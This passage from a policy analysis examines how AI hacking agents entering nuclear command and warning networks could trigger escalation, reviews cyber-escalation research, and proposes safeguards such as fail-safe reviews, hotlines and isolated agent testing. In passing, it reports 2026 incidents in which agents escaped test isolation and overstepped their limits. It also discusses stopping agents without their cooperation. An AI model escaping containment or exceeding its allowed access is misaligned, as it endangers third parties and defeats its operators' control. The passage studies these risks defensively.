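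Attribution could be harder next time. Many of the hackers were sympathisers with unclear links to either government. The Stimson Center warns that a mistaken accusation could cause escalation or public pressure to retaliate. It also says that neither country has a well-established procedure for publicly attributing an attack.

### Experiments on how people respond

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the weapon, which real events cannot. Schneider (2018) describes one in which Americans read about an attack on a power plant. The scenario had nine versions, which varied the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm, such as economic damage or deaths. From this line of work, Schneider and the political scientist Sarah Kreps concluded that cyberattacks may not provoke the same emotional reaction as other attacks. They called this difference a "firebreak", a gap that keeps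 a cyber conflict from spreading into a physical one.

The firebreak looks less dependable in the most recent experiment. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia that caused 12 casualties. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group backed by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated backer.

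Sukin and Hedgecock found that 40.7% of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from their scoring method, which counted a physical response to a cyberattack as escalation and left cadets responding to an armed attack with fewer ways to escalate. To check for this, they calculated how often random choices would count as escalation. After a cyberattack by an Iranian-backed group, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected from random choices. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected. Random choices would produce only 14 points of the 45-point gap between these two groups of cadets, so the scoring method does not explain most of the difference.

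About a third of cadets responded to a cyberattack with physical force, which is hard to reconcile with a firm firebreak between cyber and physical conflict. But they were less likely to choose the most serious option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed attack. In their written answers, many said they wanted to deter another attack without starting a larger war. The results suggest that cyberattacks with casualties can provoke force, at least against a country without nuclear weapons. An intrusion into a nuclear network would probably cause no casualties, but it could threaten something leaders value much more than a small outpost.

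*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on a larger war game, with 1,090 players in 394 games. Players chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change their choice. A threat was about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, but players made threats against cyberattacks much less often, apparently because they saw cyberattacks as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may be less escalatory than people first feared.

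Some researchers go further and argue that cyber operations calm crises. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) called them a "valuable escalatory offramp", since they let a government respond without using force. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, objected that the simulations and surveys behind this claim were not designed to test it. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) has since made a similar argument based on an experimental war game.

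Different uses of the cyber options may explain why this seems to conflict with Schneider and colleagues' finding that a cyber option made teams bolder. A state can shut down a rival's website in reply to a border clash instead of launching an air strike, whereas shutting down the rival's nuclear command makes an air strike on its missiles look safer.

### Why have victims held back?

The usual explanations for restraint fit ordinary cyber conflict better than they fit an intrusion into a nuclear system.

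Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, both emphasise that most cyberattacks do little physical damage and that victims can often repair it. A victim that has lost some data or a few days of service has little reason to start a war over it. An intrusion into NC3 might also break nothing, but the victim would still worry that it might soon be unable to launch its missiles.

Secrecy and deniability also help limit escalation. Lonergan and Lonergan argue in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that a government that has not publicly accused anyone is under less pressure to retaliate. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research on the Gulf states in which governments chose face-saving responses even when they were confident who had attacked them. This should partly apply to nuclear networks, since a government would probably keep an intrusion into them secret. But secrecy relieves only public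 pressure, not leaders' private fear that they are about to lose their forces, and it may prevent the two governments from clearing up a misunderstanding.

Weak emotional reactions to cyber operations probably matter less in the nuclear case. The survey evidence for them comes mainly from the public, but a few officials and officers would deal with an intrusion into a warning system, and they would understand what it could mean. The restraint of vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' game is better evidence here because many of the players were experienced professionals.

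Lindsay and Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, suggest that states also hold back because they depend on one another and on shared networks. An attack on a rival's banks could damage the attacker's own economy. North Korea, which trades little and depends less on the internet than its rivals, has less to lose this way than China. Nuclear command has no commercial role like that of banks, although entanglement gives an attacker other reasons to hesitate.

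Even researchers who expect restraint make an exception for nuclear systems. Lonergan and Lonergan find that cyber operations could cause inadvertent escalation under a narrow set of conditions, including threats to NC3. Researchers who expect restraint and those who expect escalation therefore disagree less about nuclear command than about cyber operations in general.

The incident records can't be used to determine whether intrusions into nuclear command systems lead to escalation, because so few public cases involve those systems. Even if ten of the 433 recorded operations had reached a nuclear command system and all ten had ended without escalation, the chance of escalation could still be as high as 26% per intrusion, at the 95% confidence level. The public record probably contains fewer than ten such cases.

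### What agents might change

Cyber operations have also been slow and difficult to prepare. Lindsay points out that almost every one needs custom engineering and extensive intelligence about its target. A victim that discovers an exploit can repair the flaw, so states have reason to save their best exploits and to keep using them quietly for espionage. This restraint depends on exploits being scarce. If agents can find replacements quickly, a government loses less by using one, though access to isolated systems would remain scarce.

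Agents could also make exploits expire sooner, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Gartzke and Lindsay have argued that a state with a secret advantage of this kind may feel pressure to use it, together with ordinary military force, before the advantage disappears. Faster repairs could add to that pressure, especially if leaders are as confident in their exploits as the players were.

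States have presumably avoided many cyber operations because they expected a dangerous response, so the ones they carried out were safer than a random selection would have been. When an agent strays into a nuclear network, its operators never decided that the target was worth the risk, so the calm reactions to past operations are a poor guide to how a state would react to discovering the agent.

No published experiment appears to have tested how human players respond to an autonomous agent in their nuclear command system. Simulations in which AI models play national leaders do not test this, because they show what the models would choose.

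## What can reduce the risk?

A safeguard can act at any step between an agent's intrusion and a leader's dangerous decision. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole chain, but a safeguard that works during a crisis is more useful than one that works only in calm periods. Some measures would also deprive governments of information or readiness that they think they need.

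Most of the public promises governments have made in this area are about keeping humans in control of nuclear launch. These promises are useful and easy to make, but they mainly address a danger other than cyber intrusion by AI agents.

### Human control of launch

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". According to the Congressional Research Service, these safeguards include checking that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The section is a statement of policy, which leaves the Pentagon to judge what counts as a compromise.

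In its 2022 posture review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence. Britain and France use almost the same phrase. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the information behind the decision.

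The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) records these statements but none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3, urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, and listed "exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI systems that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject.

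The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, and *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding. Despite their votes, the United States, Britain and France probably don't want machines to launch weapons, since all three had already declared that they oppose it.

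At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The newest commitment comes from President Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) as saying both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version is much narrower. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding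 will work.

### When the human is misinformed

Even if every government kept these promises of human control, an intruder could alter the data behind a commander's assessment and lead a president to order a response to an attack that wasn't happening. Human control prevents a machine from launching by itself, but that is not one of the steps in the chain. It helps with the chain only if the person deciding has the time and the means to find the mistake.

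A case reported in 2026 suggests that people need time to check AI reports before acting on them. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), retells a CNN report about an American special operations analyst who used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. This account is second-hand and the Pentagon declined to comment, so it needs some caution. If it is accurate, the chatbot made the error without any tampering, several people in the loop believed it, and the senior analyst stopped the operation because there was still time to reread the report.

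Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that people need it to keep up.

The American, British and French promise about "informing" decisions could close part of this gap. Before a warning reaches the president, for example, someone would have to look at sensor data the AI has not processed. None of the three governments appears to have published what the promise requires in practice.

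### Fail-safe reviews and yearly assessments

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear forces and NC3 for ways they could lead to unauthorised, mistaken or accidental use. The review covers people and procedures as well as computers, so it can find weaknesses at every step of the chain. A state can also carry one out without a rival's agreement.

The United States held an independent review of its nuclear safeguards at the end of the Cold War, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. In December 2021, Congress ordered another in section 1644 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022. The law called for an independent review of nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the warning system, covering "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed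 the plan. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings, so outsiders can't tell what the review found or changed.

Congress ordered that review before agents could do much. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that take AI into account. She argues that older reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold:

- that systems behave largely as their designers intended;
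- that human judgement is central to decisions;
- that engineers can adequately test a technology before they rely on it.

She also sees a shortage of people who could do the work. Those who build frontier models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review would therefore have to give AI specialists access to some of a country's most closely held secrets, which is probably its biggest drawback. A government examining itself will also miss some problems, especially in a country where nobody can safely tell the leadership that the command system is weak.

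US law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would hold up under cyberattack (title 10, section 499). In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, Congress also required a cyber defence plan for NC3 based on actual threats. The yearly assessments mostly address the first step, by making it harder for an agent to get in. Unlike most of the measures in this section, they are already in place, but their results are secret, and no test can show that a complex system has no flaws.

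A year is also becoming a long time to wait between assessments. If agents keep improving at the pace the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the tasks they can complete will grow nearly sixfold in that time. A system that passed in January might face much more capable intruders by December. More frequent testing with current models would help, though testers would have to use copies of the equipment or accept some risk of disrupting the real systems.

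### Independent routes, separation and time

The Pentagon could cheaply keep an independent check on warnings by refusing any upgrade that removes the last route for them that bypasses the main processing centre. Adding a new independent route would cost much more. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising American NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, and new satellites and radars account for a good part of such programmes.

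Manual fallbacks include telephone calls to radar sites, printed procedures and radios that don't depend on the main network. The United States already has staff check warnings by voice. These methods are slow and need regular practice, and the person who answers the phone may be looking at the same corrupted screen. Phone checks work best when that person can read the instrument directly. Leaders who expect to be able to send orders by a backup route also have less reason to fear when a link to their forces goes silent.

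Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make it less likely that an agent sent against conventional forces ended up in NC3. It would also be expensive, since the military would have to buy and run duplicates of many systems. There would probably be fewer incidents, but each might be more frightening, because interference with a purely nuclear system is harder to explain innocently. Separation is probably still worth it, since an agent kept out of nuclear systems can't alarm the people who run them.

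Time may be the most valuable of these safeguards, at least against a false report of incoming missiles. A leader who can wait half an hour doesn't need special technology to detect the deception. Waiting requires a force that would survive an attack and war plans that don't depend on launching before the enemy's missiles arrive. A country that relies on missiles in known locations would have to accept that it might lose them by waiting. More time helps less when a communications link goes silent or an unexplained intruder is found in a system.

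States can also limit what an intruder could learn. Acton suggests that militaries consider no longer tracking their own mobile missiles after dispersal. Only the crew of an American missile submarine knows where it is on patrol, so nobody can steal its position from a network ashore. Commanders who stopped tracking their missiles would know less about their own forces, but finding an intruder in the network would give them less reason to fear an imminent attack.

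### AI as a defender

The argument for using AI to protect nuclear networks is that attackers will use it to look for flaws, and defenders who don't use it too will find those flaws after the attackers do.

Opponents worry about putting AI where its mistakes could mislead people. A monitoring model gives an intruder one more piece of software to deceive, and even a very accurate model would raise many false alarms. If one watched each of the roughly 250 systems in American NC3 and raised a false alarm on each system once every thousand hours, staff would receive about six false alarms a day, or 84 during a two-week crisis. Experienced staff might learn to ignore all alarms, including a real one, while less experienced staff might conclude that the country was under a broad cyberattack.

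Much of this disagreement disappears when the uses are considered separately. A model that searches a copy of the software for flaws, with no connection to the live system, brings most of the benefit and little of the danger. A model that combines sensor reports into a single assessment for commanders is much riskier, because a mistake affects everything they see. Network monitoring falls in between, and would be safer if a person had to confirm each alert before it went up the chain of command.

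Finding flaws faster also creates pressure to repair them faster, and repairs can break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. On a smaller scale, a badly installed circuit card cut off communication with 50 nuclear missiles in 2010. If a hurried repair disabled a warning site during a confrontation, officers might mistake the outage for a cyberattack.

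Engineers can reduce this risk by repairing one of two duplicate systems and watching it before they touch the other. This leaves a known flaw open for longer, but it may still be the better choice in a crisis, unless there are signs that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

### Restraint in entering each other's systems

Besides improving their defences, states could reduce the risk by attempting fewer intrusions themselves. Acton recommends starting unilaterally, with stricter rules for approving operations. Under his proposal, the American president would personally decide on any cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or command systems. Planners would have to offer at least one alternative that left those forces and systems untouched. The military and intelligence officers who propose such operations generally have no training in how foreign leaders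 think, so specialists in that subject would help judge the danger.

This procedure would cost little, though Acton admits it would be hard to do well. Officials tend to give too little weight to a small chance of catastrophe when the intelligence gain is immediate. It is not publicly known whether any nuclear-armed state follows such a procedure in full.

Approving an AI agent's operation at the start is not enough, because nobody knows then where the agent will go. The president would have to approve limits as well as a target, and the agent would have to stop and ask when it reached those limits. Agents in the 2026 test incidents were poor at noticing that they had gone too far, so to make the limits dependable, operators would have to enforce them from outside the agent by restricting its connections and tools.

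States could go further by agreeing not to conduct any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and NC3. Inspectors could not verify compliance the way they count missiles, because they could not confirm that a country has no hidden access to another's networks. Acton accepts this but argues that states might still be able to enforce the agreement, since a government tempted to cheat would have to consider that the other side might find the intrusion and respond in kind.

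If a country violates an agreement not to break into nuclear systems, responding in kind means breaking into its nuclear systems, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent. The victim might also retaliate against the wrong country. Retaliation depends on finding the intruder, and skilled intruders have often gone unnoticed for a year or more. A less dangerous penalty, such as public exposure or the loss of some other benefit, would probably be a better basis for an agreement, though a weaker deterrent.

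One encouraging precedent is the 2015 agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither country would steal intellectual property by hacking to help its companies. Three years later an American counterintelligence agency assessed that Chinese activity was below its earlier level, and Acton infers that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. China was reorganising its military cyber forces at about the same time, so the agreement may not fully explain the decline. States would also find it harder to give up spying on an enemy's nuclear forces than to give up commercial theft.

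If states agreed not to intrude into each other's nuclear systems, they would mainly lose intelligence, and a government without it might assume the worst in a crisis. Satellites and intercepted signals would still provide some of it. A narrower agreement could allow espionage and ban only operations that change or block the systems. States would accept this more easily because they could keep spying, but it would remove much less of the danger because a state that finds an intruder can't easily tell which kind of operation it is.

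Any agreement would also need to define the systems it protects, which is difficult when so many have conventional uses. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since the early 1990s, under an agreement not to attack them. With a similar list of command networks, operators would know what to avoid, but few governments would want to give one to a rival. Acton suggests a smaller first step, in which states assure one another that only a head of state or government could approve an operation against nuclear systems, including those that also have conventional uses.

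### Could a ban cover autonomous agents?

States could agree not to send an agent into another country's nuclear or shared networks without a person approving each significant step. They would lose little intelligence, because spying under human direction could continue. Unlike a complete ban on spying, the rule would also give them a selfish reason to comply, because it would protect them from being blamed for their own agent's mistakes.

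Compliance would be almost impossible to check from outside. The traces an intruder leaves may suggest that software was choosing its own steps, but they can't show whether someone in another country approved each one. Human approval could also become a formality if an agent asked for it hundreds of times an hour.

The Trump–Xi understanding doesn't clearly cover this case. An agent sent to copy files is probably not a "major military action", and neither government has said whether a cyberattack would be one. An agreement between states also wouldn't bind a criminal group, or a company whose agent escaped from a test. For those cases, a more practical rule might require a government to report and help remove any agent that came from its territory, regardless of intent.

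An agent that enters a nuclear network by accident might be more likely to withdraw if the network were marked as nuclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been working on a "digital emblem" to mark the computers of hospitals and aid organisations as protected. A similar emblem for nuclear systems would also help hostile agents find their targets, so militaries would probably refuse to use it.

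### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

If an intrusion happens anyway, contact between governments may be the last chance to correct a mistake before a leader acts on it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with missile-warning systems or related communications, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement is still the closest thing to a rule for handling an intrusion by a stray agent, but it covers only those two countries.

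Since 1988 the two governments have also run nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock and exchange standard notices, for example before missile tests. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents too. Relations have since become much worse, and in 2023 Russia stopped sending most of the notices required by the New START arms treaty, though it said it would go on announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. Officials who send standard notices every week know that the line works and who is at the other end, which is an advantage over a leader's phone call.

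The United States and China have less to build on. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, neither of which defines an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent said in November that the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, but he gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is serious enough to report.

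That question would matter a great deal for an agent in a warning network. A company's model that escaped from a test would fit the description of an AI incident fairly well, but a government might be much slower to report an agent that its own intelligence service had sent. The message would also have to reach the officers who watch for missiles. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not, and an AI channel run by economic officials could fail in the same way unless it connects to those officers.

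A crisis hotline is useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a crisis network that leaders of several nuclear-armed states could use even if ordinary communications failed. Its designers want the equipment to be simple and open to inspection, so that no government has to trust another's technology. A shared network would be useful in a crisis where a third country was the real intruder, because all the suspected governments could join the same conversation. CATALINK is still a proposal, and governments would have to buy, test and practise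 with it during calm periods, when it seems least urgent.

### What would make "this was not us" believable?

A working line only delivers the message, and a bare denial is weak evidence.

A government can more easily support the claim "this agent is ours, but we didn't send it to you", because it can explain how to find and remove the agent. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20% chance that the entry was an accident. Suppose also that a government would hand over these details 80% of the time after a real accident, but only 5% of the time if it had ordered the intrusion. Receiving them would raise the victim's estimate from 20% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an admission that requires the sender to give something up is far more persuasive than a denial that doesn't.

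An early message to the state whose systems were breached would reduce the risk further, as would visible restraint, such as cancelling a missile test or keeping bombers on the ground. But the sender would give up its access and admit that it had lost control of an agent, so some governments would rather stay silent and accept the risk.

A government would find it harder to support a claim that it was not involved at all, because nobody can prove that they did nothing. It could offer evidence that the same intruder had entered its own networks, or help trace the real source. An AI company might be able to confirm from its records which customer was running the agent, but no such records would exist if someone had downloaded the model and run it privately.

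### What AI developers and operators can do

AI developers can help prevent intrusions before anyone has to interpret one. Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their most capable hacking models, which keeps the best tools from most criminals until open-weight models catch up, though it does little about states that can build their own. Defenders can use those months to repair office networks. Nuclear equipment usually takes longer to repair, so its operators need access to the models well before general release, and ideally before attackers have anything comparable.

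The 2026 incidents suggest that an easier improvement would be to make sure isolated tests really are isolated. Operators could check the isolation before every run, block outside connections with separate equipment, and set the test to stop automatically if unusual traffic appears. Some tests need outside tools, but operators can copy those in beforehand. The tests would be less realistic and take longer to prepare, but these seem like small drawbacks compared with an agent getting into someone else's network.

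Operators who run agents outside tests could keep records that they can't later alter and have a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. Both would also help one government show another what had happened.

Notifying governments is the least developed of these measures. A developer can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic did not find one of its January 2026 intrusions until August. Existing reporting deadlines are also too long, because the victim of an intrusion into a warning system might have only hours to decide what the intrusion meant. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also may not cover an intrusion that hurt nobody.

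A better arrangement would give AI developers one government office to call at any hour, even before they had finished investigating, and some protection from punishment for honest early reports. The office would need authority to pass the warning abroad the same day through a risk reduction centre or hotline. Early reports would often be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and a mistaken notice about a nuclear network could itself cause alarm. The first message should therefore separate what the developer knows from what it suspects, and include a time for the next update.
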